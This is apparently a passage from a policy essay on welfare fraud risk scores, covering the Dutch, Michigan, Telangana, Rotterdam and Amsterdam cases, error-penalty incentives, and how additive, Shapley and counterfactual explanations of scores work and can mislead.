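Together, these arguments support a strict standard for stopping payments, but they don't rule out checks. An agency can think wrongful exclusion is much worse than missed misuse and still use a risk score to choose whom to check.

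### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a state contribution to day care costs, worth up to 90% for low earners. From 2013 the tax authority, which paid the benefit, pursued fraud so harshly that it ruined thousands of innocent families. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, cites an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds, while Gilman puts the number of accused parents at up to 30,000. Many had to repay thousands of euros that they did not have. They had to prove their innocence but could not find out what was missing from their applications.

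A parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service*. The Dutch government says about 69,500 parents had asked for redress by the end of 2023. NL Times reported that by October 2024 officials had recognised almost 38,000 people as affected.

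Some of the worst harms are the hardest to trace to a cause. Gilman reports that the authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care. *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (NL Times, 2022) reports that the Dutch statistics office compared lists of victims and care placements but did not investigate what had caused the placements.

The tax authority did use a learned model, which Amnesty International (2021) calls a risk classification model, to score applications by their risk of inaccuracy. It was in use from April 2013 to July 2020 and gave people on low incomes higher scores, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). But the model was only used to select whom officials looked at. It did not make parents prove their innocence or set the sums they had to repay. According to BTW Media's summary, a later parliamentary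 inquiry blamed all three branches of the state, including judges who upheld harsh decisions and politicians who wanted tougher enforcement. The counts of victims also don't separate parents selected by the model from those whom officials found in other ways.

In the scandal, officials overestimated *p*. Gilman quotes a parliamentary finding that the authority's mistrust came from assuming that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. With the invented values above, even 80% would have been too low to justify suspending anyone before a check.

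### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud and decide cases. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. Over the next two years it accused about 40,000 people of fraud and demanded up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

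According to Gilman, when MiDAS found a discrepancy, it put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account and gave her ten days to answer. The program looked back six years, so many claimants had long since stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency did not write to tell them to do so. If a claimant did not reply, the program recorded a finding of fraud.

Many of the discrepancies were not real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job. MiDAS would assign her $500 of earnings for each week, so when she truthfully reported earning nothing in week ten, she appeared to be hiding income. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of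 one batch of 6,872 reversed findings to this averaging. Australia's Robodebt scheme later averaged incomes in a similar way.

Accounts of MiDAS often mention a 93% error rate. That figure comes from an early review in which officials found that 20,965 of 22,427 cases were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final review found a lower rate across 62,784 cases that people had not appealed, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Officials reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, which works out to about 70% overall.

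The state said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. They might still have owed the overpayment, but not the penalty. So MiDAS mostly misclassified errors as fraud, and the fourfold penalty made those mistakes ruinous for claimants.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that people lost their homes, cars and wages, and that some still fail credit checks. The number of bankruptcies is uncertain, since Gilman gives it as more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another. The state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, so by that measure MiDAS looked like a success. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but about 3,000 victims waited until 2024 for a $20 million settlement.

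The federal appeal ruling *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023) describes MiDAS as software that followed "logic trees", which are branching sets of fixed rules, so it was not a learned model. Replacing a learned model with fixed rules therefore doesn't protect people if the agency still treats a failure to respond as proof of fraud.

### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

The Indian state of Telangana gives poor families cards that let them buy rice for one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40. Families who own a car do not qualify. Since 2016 the state has used a system called Samagra Vedika to check this and other conditions against as many as 30 government databases.

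The databases have no reliable common identifier, and clerks spell the same name in different ways, so Samagra Vedika uses entity resolution to match records across databases. The software compares pairs of records by details such as name, address and date of birth, and scores how likely they are to belong to the same person (Amnesty International, 2024). It then groups the records that seem to match into one profile.

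A wrong match can leave a family without subsidised food. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow whose husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw. The system wrongly matched him to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Bee traced the car's real owner, and officials accepted that the match was wrong. They then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high, which the reporters found was untrue. By January 2024 she had gone more than seven years without subsidised food.

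Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika cannot be responsible for all of these, because the state only began testing it in the food scheme in 2016. In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India ordered officials in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) to verify in the field all the cards cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives. According to the petition, there were 1.9 million such cards, and their holders had received no hearing. Deccan Herald put the number at 2.1 million and reported that the state had considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card.

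By July 2022, 491,899 people had applied for verification. Officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. These approvals are evidence of thousands of wrongful exclusions, but 7.5% isn't an error rate for all the cancelled cards. Most former cardholders had not applied, and those who did may have been more likely to qualify, which would make the figure too high. The figure would be too low if officials wrongly refused other people as they refused Bee. Some families may also have become eligible only after losing their cards.

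Jayesh Ranjan, the senior state official responsible for information technology, defended the system, saying that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He also told South First that the algorithm filtered out spurious applications with an efficiency of up to 95%, compared with 84% before. If he meant that it catches 95 of every 100 spurious applications, the figure is useful, but it doesn't show how many genuine applications the system rejects.

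Machine learning contributed to these exclusions by matching records, not by predicting fraud. Once the software had linked a family to a car, a fixed rule made them ineligible. The re-verification figures don't distinguish wrong matches from outdated records or mistakes by officials. Amnesty International couldn't get the access to the software it needed to complete an audit. In July 2026 campaigners were still asking the state to carry out the court's order, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026). By then the state was planning a new card with AI-based profiles of every beneficiary.

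### Putting a price on harm to a family

Both decision rules need harm and money on the same scale, and some people will object that no sum is equivalent to losing a home or a child. Compensation payments don't measure what families lost. Dutch parents who had been through a full assessment received about €40,400 on average, and the total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. But about 60% of the Dutch parents received exactly €30,000, a flat minimum that the government had chosen. Lawyers negotiated the Michigan settlement, which comes to about $6,700 a person.

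Dutch officials also had to balance the same two mistakes when compensating parents. They thought the tax authority's records of its letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had not received one. NL Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in June that about 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. That number is disputed, but the government had knowingly risked paying too many people so that it would not turn away real victims.

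The cost of missed misuse is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on whether the claimant's gain is counted. If a poor cleaner keeps £2,000 she was not entitled to, taxpayers lose £2,000 and she gains it. An economist who counted everyone's welfare equally might put the social loss well below £2,000, while a finance ministry would count the full amount and add that Parliament never agreed to give her the money.

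Typical cases are also a poor guide to *H*, because a few families suffer far more than the rest. If one wrongful suspension in a hundred leads to an eviction that does £50,000 of harm, evictions alone add £500 to *H*.

An agency can decide about suspensions without knowing exactly how much harm a wrongful one does. With *B* at £300, an agency that suspends households at a 9% chance of irregularity is acting as if a wrongful suspension did less than £30 of harm. Few people would defend that figure. Someone who refuses to put a monetary value on the harm can reach the same result by banning suspensions that rest on a score alone. For ordinary checks, the burden is smaller and easier to estimate, for example by asking claimants how long the paperwork took.

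### Overpayments and unclaimed entitlement in the UK

Missed misuse also involves large sums. The DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025-26, or 3.2% of its spending on benefits and pensions, and about two-thirds of that was fraud. Universal Credit accounted for £6.7 billion of the overpayments.

Enforcement seems to be having some effect. Overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in a year, mostly because of a drop in fraud over earnings. The rate is now the lowest since the benefit's full introduction in 2019-20. The National Audit Office reports the department's estimate that its counter-fraud work saved £4.5 billion in the three years to March 2025. Only £4.4 million of that came from the advances model, so the figure is evidence for checking claims in general, but not much evidence about learned risk scores.

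No agency can remove misuse completely at a reasonable cost. The head of the National Audit Office now thinks a rate below 1% is unfeasible under the present benefits system, because benefits that respond to people's needs depend on what claimants report. Reaching that rate would require a different system or much more intensive and expensive controls. The checking rule also applies to a whole country, since beyond some point the next check costs more than it finds.

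Claimants also went without £4.9 billion they were eligible for, about half the amount that the DWP overpaid. The problem is worst in disability benefits. Around a tenth of people on Personal Independence Payment and a fifth of those on Disability Living Allowance receive too little, usually because they have not told the department that their condition has got worse. These figures cover only existing claimants, so they leave out people who never claimed or whom the department wrongly turned away.

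Auditors have qualified the department's accounts for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error. Their judgement excludes £3.7 billion of the £4.9 billion that claimants missed out on, because claimants have no legal right to that money until they report the change in their circumstances. Even if the auditors are right about the law, this gives managers more reason to look for overpayments than for people who are missing out.

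### How error penalties encourage AI in American food assistance

Financial penalties can strengthen that incentive. States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food, but the federal government has historically paid for all the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits, depending on the rate. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) reports that the national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year and that 35 states had rates high enough to pay. U.S. Digital Response's *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026) warns that two-thirds of states will each owe at least $100 million a year from fiscal year 2028 unless their rates fall.

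States have started buying AI to bring error rates down. SAS, a software company, sells a SNAP tool that gives possible errors a risk score so that staff can begin with the most likely ones. The company said the tool had gone from a "nice-to-have" to a "must-have". Nevada has spent about $1 million on it, and West Virginia nearly $900,000. Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning, although seven members of Congress questioned spending it on "relatively unproven" technology. Advocates told Axios they saw little evidence of safeguards (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

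Financial penalties can give states more reason to look for small payment errors. Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89% in 2025, and the state could owe about $300 million in fiscal year 2028, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). The state's new tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes before staff approve a case. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 of possible errors, or less than $9 a case. Because each error also counts towards the possible penalty, these checks may be worth more staff time than that amount suggests.

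In the checking rule, the penalty raises *G* for the state but leaves the burden on families unchanged. A random check in the invented example failed because its £60 gain was less than its £98.80 cost. If a penalty doubled the value of each irregularity found, the gain would be £120 and the same check would pass, though no family would be better off.

Better checks can still help claimants, because a mistake that staff catch before approval won't turn into a debt months later, and some mistakes leave families with too little. Michigan says its specialists remain responsible for every decision, and Nevada says its tool has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. But Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags cases with nothing wrong, so nobody outside the state can estimate the burden on eligible families.

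The error rate counts underpayments as well as overpayments, and most of the errors are unintentional. It is therefore not a fraud rate either, although people in the debate often treat it as one. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes an application process full of confusion and accidental mistakes. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which wants stricter checks, cites the rate as evidence of "waste, fraud, and abuse", but acknowledges that it includes mistakes by claimants and state agencies. It also points out that the rate leaves out some fraud, such as shops that trade benefits for cash. A state could therefore halve its error rate by training its staff to calculate incomes correctly, without stopping any fraud.

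A state could also lower its error rate by asking for so many documents that families with irregular earnings give up. Their cases are the easiest to get wrong, so the rate would fall as they left, even if they were all eligible. The main error rate does not count families whom a state wrongly refuses. Officials measure those mistakes separately, and the new penalty does not depend on them.

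## What kinds of explanation a score can be given

An officer who decides to check a flagged household still has to know what to look into. She can't tell from a 9% chance of an irregularity whether to ask about a job, a partner or a bank account. An explanation of how the score came about might help her. But people use the word "explanation" for several different things, and an explanation that answers one question can be useless for another.

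### An additive score

The easiest score to explain is an additive one, in which each fact about a household adds a fixed number of points. Suppose an agency's model starts every household at −0.60. It adds 0.35 if the household has received a benefit before, 0.40 if it has had three or more registered addresses, and 0.20 if it has declared any assets. A family with all three gets

−0.60 + 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.35.

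The model turns this total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and the family's 0.35 becomes 0.587. The agency flags every score above 0.56, so it flags the family. Without the address points, the total would be −0.05 and the score 0.488, so the agency would not flag the family.

That is a complete explanation of the flag, but it gives the officer no information about entitlement. Suppose the benefit is for people who live in the district and have less than £6,000 in savings. The family may have moved twice, reported both moves and declared £900 of savings, in which case it is entitled. A second family with the same three facts may also have £20,000 in an undeclared account. Both families score 0.587 and get the same explanation, because the model's inputs are the same for both.

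France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, gives more than 13 million households a score like this. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes the version the agency used from 2014 to 2020, which had 33 variables, including the number of addresses a person had lived at. Each possible value of a variable had a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, and the model put the total through the same logistic function.

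### Explaining the whole model

An explanation of the whole model covers which facts the model uses, how much weight each has, what analysts trained it to predict and how often its flags are right. An officer could learn from it, for example, that the French model predicts overpayments of at least €600 a month lasting six months or more, whether or not anyone was dishonest. This kind of explanation does not cover why a particular family is on her list.

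With an additive score, someone who has the weights and the family's records can work out how much each variable added to the score. CNAF put its source code online for the first time in 2026, with a new model that leaves out the most sensitive or disputed variables. But the calculation is complicated, because CNAF (2025) planned to run two models side by side from January 2026 to March 2027 and calculate each month's score from both, in proportions that change over time. The officer also has to know that the score selected the family. Local offices pick some cases because of inconsistencies in a file or a report from another organisation, according to CNAF (2026), and the weights can't explain those selections.

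A published rule may still not be sensible. In the older French model, a person's score went down if she had emailed the agency within the last two months, up if her last email was three to four months old, and down again at five months. The rule is easy to follow, but the reporters could not find out how the agency chose the cut-offs, which could raise a household's score from 0.52 to above the usual level for a flag. The French lawyers' union SAF belongs to a coalition that is challenging the scoring in court. SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) welcomes the published code but argues that transparency is not enough, because CNAF had acknowledged in an internal 2025 study that the algorithm had discriminatory effects.

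### Explaining one score

A reason code is a short label for whichever fact raised a score most, such as "three or more registered addresses". An officer can use it to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show how much that fact mattered, what else raised the score or what lowered it.

Feature contributions fill some of that gap by giving a number for each fact. In the invented score, the points are the contributions if the family is compared with a household to which none of the three facts applies. An analyst could just as well compare the family with the average household. Suppose 60% of households have received a benefit before, 10% have had three addresses and 25% have declared assets. The average total is then −0.30, and the family's total is 0.65 above it.

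| Fact | Compared with a household that has none of the facts | Compared with the average household |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier benefit | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Three addresses | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Declared assets | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The earlier benefit drops from second place to last because most households have had one. Both columns are correct, so an officer who sees "contribution: 0.14" needs to know which comparison produced that figure.

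The second column contains Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. The method adds the facts to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact changes the result. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the formula for the value of fact *i*:

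φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

Here *n* is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set *S* of facts that leaves out *i*. The last bracket is the change in the model's expected output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. The values always add up to the difference between the household's result and the average result.

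The order in which facts are added matters when the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a different model adds 0.60 only if a household has both three addresses and assets, and the household is compared with one that has neither. Whichever fact is added second gets the whole 0.60, so each has a Shapley value of 0.30 when averaged over the two orders. But removing either fact would lower the score by the full 0.60. A Shapley value is therefore a fair share of the credit, and an officer should not read it as the amount by which the score would fall without that fact.

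### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "If you had had fewer than three registered addresses, the agency would not have flagged you." People can understand it without knowing statistics. To produce one, a program usually searches for the smallest change to the household's data that alters the outcome.

The family in the example has three such explanations. Its score would have been 0.5 without the earlier benefit and 0.537 without the assets, both below the threshold. An agency that sends the family only one of the three explanations leaves out two others that are also true.

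A counterfactual also isn't advice about what to do. The family can't undo an earlier benefit claim. Counterfactuals often ignore how one fact affects another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes this point with the example of income and savings. A family that spent its savings on a deposit for a new flat would lose the asset points but add another address.

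### Where the data came from

An officer can also ask where a fact came from, who recorded it and when. Suppose the register lists three addresses for the family: "12 Mill Road", "Flat 2, 12 Mill Road" and "40 Station Street". The first two are the same home, so the family has had only two addresses. The model should not have added the 0.40, and the family should not have been flagged. A list of contributions would not reveal this mistake, because the model calculated correctly from a wrong record. But the officer also needs the contribution to know that the mistake decided the outcome, because the source of the record doesn't show how much it affected the score.

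| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | What does the tool respond to, and how often is it right? | Why it flagged this family |
| Reason code | Where should I look first? | Sizes, and everything else that moved the score |
| Contributions, including Shapley values | How much of the score goes with each fact? | What would happen if a fact changed |
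| Counterfactual | What change would have prevented the flag? | The other changes that would also have prevented it |
| Source of the data | Is the record right? | How much the record affected the score |

None of the five answers whether the family is entitled to its benefit.

### Rotterdam's model

The invented score has three facts and four numbers, whereas the model Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients had 315 inputs. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data, some of which the city released by accident.

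The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted a person by up to nine questions, such as whether she was a woman, with each answer determining the next question, and gave a number at the end of the branch. Each new tree was trained to reduce the errors of those before it, and the model combined all 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Being a woman or having a child therefore did not add a fixed number of points. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains that being male could raise one person's score and lower another's, because men and women went down different branches.

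Analysts trained the model on 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The model's scores therefore probably overstated the risk. If it was calibrated on its training data, a score of 0.6 would mean a chance of under 30% that a recipient had broken a rule. Only 52 of the people in the training data were under 27, although a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still by far the most important input, and being younger raised the score.

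Some inputs had lost their meaning before the model used them. The system recorded a 1 if a caseworker had written a comment about someone and a 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect. About half the people had the code 0 for their native language, and the city did not know what the code meant. An officer who saw "language: 0" among the reasons for a flag would have learned nothing about the person.

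Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means its flags were right 1.5 times as often as random picks, about 32% of flags were right, and about two in three flagged people had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Being right 1.5 times as often is better than random guessing, but it is a small improvement for a model that uses 315 pieces of personal information.

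The reporters learned most by running the model. They first compared the scores of different groups, then changed one fact for everybody in copies of the data and left the rest alone. In the first test, parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. When the reporters changed the data so that everybody had one child, the high-risk group became only 1.09 times as large. So most of the difference came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship.

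The reporters also started with a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815th on a list where people ranked above about 27,000 could face investigation. Changing his sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children, a recent break-up after a long relationship, and trouble paying bills raised it by another 7,360, past the cut-off. These changes are counterfactuals, and in a model with branches, how much each one moves the rank depends on the order in which the reporters made them.

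Such tests show what changes a score but not whether the score is right. Rotterdam withheld the investigations' outcomes, so the reporters could not check whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often. Some of the people they invented may also have had combinations of traits that almost no real person has. The city accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had produced similar results.

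Recipients had none of this information. In *gekleurde technologie* (2021), the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded that people called for a re-examination could not get a proper view of the algorithm's part in it. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a report by an independent advisory commission, concludes that the model could not be meaningfully explained to citizens, which made it practically impossible for them to object. To explain a selection honestly, the city would have had to write how many of the model's trees had selected the person on age and how many on living arrangements. With a simple profile, it could have written that it selected people between two given ages who had a certain living arrangement.

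### Simple models or later explanations

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that nobody should use a model like Rotterdam's for high-stakes decisions. She wanted agencies to build models that people can understand from the start, instead of building complex ones and explaining them afterwards. A simple explanation that matched the complex model in every case could replace it, and one that didn't would be wrong about how the model scored at least one person. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) takes up this argument and adds that explaining a model afterwards can make a careless design look like a good one.

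Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model, which Shapley values and counterfactuals don't do. An exact Shapley value is a correct calculation about the model's actual output, and a counterfactual is either true or false, but both cover only part of what the model does. Defenders of explaining a model's scores afterwards can also point out that this works with any model, and that counterfactuals take little computation to produce. It lets an agency keep whatever accuracy the model's complexity provides, which can spare eligible families pointless checks.

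Much depends on how much accuracy an agency would lose by using a simpler model. Rudin thinks the loss is often small for the kind of records agencies hold. The French and Dutch figures fit that view. Of the households that the CNAF's simple models flagged, 35% had to repay something, against about 15% in random checks a few years earlier, which suggests a lift of about 2.3. Rotterdam's 500-tree model had a lift of about 1.5. The comparison is rough because the programmes, years and definitions of an irregularity differ, and because the CNAF trained its model on randomly chosen households, which may have helped more than simplicity did. An agency could settle the question for its own programme by training a simple and a complex model on the same cases and publishing both results.

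A simple method is not enough to make a score understandable if the model has too many inputs. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that even an additive score would be inscrutable with 315 inputs, especially to the people it ranks. Amsterdam's additive model used 15, according to Lighthouse Reports.

Buszydlik and colleagues also asked how explaining scores afterwards could have helped Rotterdam. Even if every explanation had been faithful and clear, explanations could have reduced only two of the five hazards they identified: officials misreading the results, and people struggling to complain about them. Explanations could not have repaired bad data, made the city tell people how it had selected them, or stopped it from investigating the same people repeatedly. When the researchers tried a standard method for producing counterfactuals on the model, some of the counterfactuals changed up to 70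 facts about a person at once.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

Different methods often explain the same score differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between their rankings of the facts was below 0.5. Disagreement is a warning sign only if the methods measure the same thing. The two columns of contributions for the invented family rank the facts differently, but neither is wrong, because they measure different things.

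Seemingly technical choices can change an explanation too. Hwang and colleagues grouped people's ages into 12 bands before calculating Shapley values for a model that predicts income. For one person, age fell from the most important fact to the fifth, although the model and its prediction stayed the same. A company that feared a lawsuit over age discrimination could use such a grouping to make age look unimportant.

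A later experiment suggests that the danger is real but uneven. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped ages in six ways and explained the predictions for 120 people with two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values, while LIME makes many small changes to a case and fits a simple additive model to the results. Both rely on random samples, so Patel first measured how much each method's answers varied between runs on identical data. The grouping changed the SHAP value for age by more than SHAP's variation between runs in all six versions. It changed LIME's value by more than LIME's own variation in only two, partly because LIME's answers were less consistent. Between 45% and 94% of people got a markedly different SHAP value for age with no change in the predicted class.

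The order of importance hardly moved, however, and the typical person kept the same top three facts, so an officer who relied only on those would seldom have noticed a difference. Patel also shows that grouping changes the model's input. With three equal bands, for example, everyone under about 41 is entered as a 29-year-old. A SHAP explanation made this way correctly explains the score of a slightly different person, so an agency should explain the data that the model actually scored.

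A dishonest developer can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look fair. SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The developer can build a model that detects these cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys such attacks. Researchers built them to show what is possible, so they are not evidence that any welfare agency has done this.

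Choosing among true counterfactuals takes no technical skill. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own standard. Suppose the agency in the invented example says that it always reports the change worth the fewest points. It should then report the family's assets, which are worth 0.20. If it mentions the addresses instead, it has cherry-picked, but the family can't tell. The agency could also look at all three explanations before announcing a standard that favours the one it likes. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure would struggle to detect cherry-picking, because its effect was often smaller than the ordinary variation between explanations. They recommend fixing the procedure in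 advance so that others can reproduce it.

### How far a counterfactual supports a challenge

Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactuals give people enough to demand that a decision be withdrawn. They separate this purpose from justifying an agency's use of a model at all, which requires evidence about the model's whole record, and from showing a person what to change to get a better decision next time. The best counterfactual for getting a better decision involves something she can change, while a challenge often needs one about something she can't, such as her race or age. So one explanation will rarely help her both challenge a decision and improve the next one.

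A counterfactual helps most when someone challenges a score as discriminatory. If a woman would not have been flagged had she been a man, she has a strong reason to ask for a review, even if another fact mattered more. But she has to receive that particular counterfactual. Two forbidden facts may also matter only in combination, so ruling out discrimination requires testing each fact alone and every combination. With three forbidden facts there are seven possibilities to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

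A person can also argue that the model's pattern doesn't fit her. The family could say that it moved twice because two landlords sold the homes it was renting, and that it reported both moves. The counterfactual shows the family that its changes of address affected the score. But to explain why its own moves are different, the family also needs some idea of why frequent moves are associated with irregularities.

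Counterfactuals are a poor way to find a wrong record, because the one a person receives may concern a different fact. Huang and Grote say it is easier and more reliable to show people their file and ask whether it is right. The family would notice the duplicate address in Mill Road at once.

Their own proposal is to let people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. The number is limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. They accept that the proposal would be expensive. They also assume, for simplicity, that the model makes the whole decision. If an officer makes the decision after the model flags a case, a counterfactual about the flag supports a weaker challenge, because the officer may have found undeclared savings in the meantime.

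### Contribution, cause, evidence and justification

The phrase "because of three addresses" can mean four things. An officer who unknowingly switches between these meanings may treat a family as dishonest based on a calculation.

The first kind of explanation gives a factor's contribution to the score. The addresses added 0.40, and confirming that requires no knowledge of the family's conduct.

The addresses were a cause of the flag in the sense that there would have been no flag without them. That doesn't mean moving house causes irregularities. Perhaps families in insecure housing move often and also miss letters from the agency, and so report changes late. Rotterdam itself said that many violations arose because recipients had to report small changes immediately, through a process many of them did not understand. If so, a clearer form would prevent more irregularities than any check on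 people's addresses.

A fact is evidence of wrongdoing if it makes wrongdoing more likely. In a logistic score, adding 0.40 points for three addresses multiplies the odds of an irregularity by e⁰·⁴, or about 1.5. If that weight is accurate and 3% of otherwise similar households with fewer addresses have an irregularity, then about 4.4% of households with three addresses have one. Having three addresses is therefore very weak evidence, and it may point to an honest error instead of fraud.

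Whether an officer is justified in acting depends on the odds, what the officer wants to do, how it would affect the family, and whether the agency should use the fact at all. El Aazani and colleagues accept missed appointments as a basis for selecting people because they are sensibly connected to the purpose of the check. They reject postcodes and the number of children, even if these predict well. They would allow more kinds of profiling if the aim were to help people correct their claims. On that view, a rise from 3% to 4.4% might justify a phone call to ask whether the family's address is up to date, but not a home visit or a suspension.

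Suppose the officer makes the call and finds that the family reported every move. Its three addresses will still be on the register next year, so the model will flag the family again unless the agency records and uses what she found.

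## Equal treatment between groups

An officer who keeps checking families with three addresses and finding nothing wrong may start to wonder whether the model puts some groups at a disadvantage. She can't find out from a single file. A complete and correct explanation of why the model flagged an applicant with a foreign passport would be the same whether it flagged foreign and Dutch applicants equally often or flagged foreign applicants twice as often. To detect a difference, somebody has to compare how often the model flags each group across all applicants.

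An explanation can reveal unequal treatment if the model uses a protected characteristic directly, as the Dutch childcare benefits model did with citizenship. Many models don't use these characteristics but still affect groups differently. Reading more files helps the officer only a little, because she sees just the flagged cases. She could count how many flags in each group were wrong, but not how many honest people in each group the model did not flag. Claimants see even less. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that people can sometimes recognise human discrimination from the person's behaviour, but discrimination by an algorithm usually stays invisible, so they may never bring a claim.

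### Four ways to compare groups

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should look at, and gave Lighthouse Reports the results for different groups. The city counted a flag as correct if the application really was worth investigating, which is a much weaker test than fraud. Before the city tried to correct the model, its results for 10,000 applicants from each group would have been:

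| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Missed | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Correctly left alone | 2,261 | 3,928 |

The share flagged is the number of flags divided by the number of applicants. The other three measures divide the number of wrong flags by different totals. For non-Dutch applicants, the false discovery rate is 1,768 out of 5,304 flags, the false positive share is 1,768 out of 10,000 applicants, and the false positive rate is 1,768 out of the 4,029 applicants who gave no reason for an investigation.

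| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

An honest non-Dutch applicant had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. But an officer with one flagged file from each group should have considered the Dutch applicant more likely to be honest. The model was therefore worse for Dutch applicants if judged only by the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged applicants who are honest.

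### Why the measures conflict

The same conflict set off a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that the tool rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because 51% of the black defendants in the data had reoffended and 39% of the white ones. Her equation is

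FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

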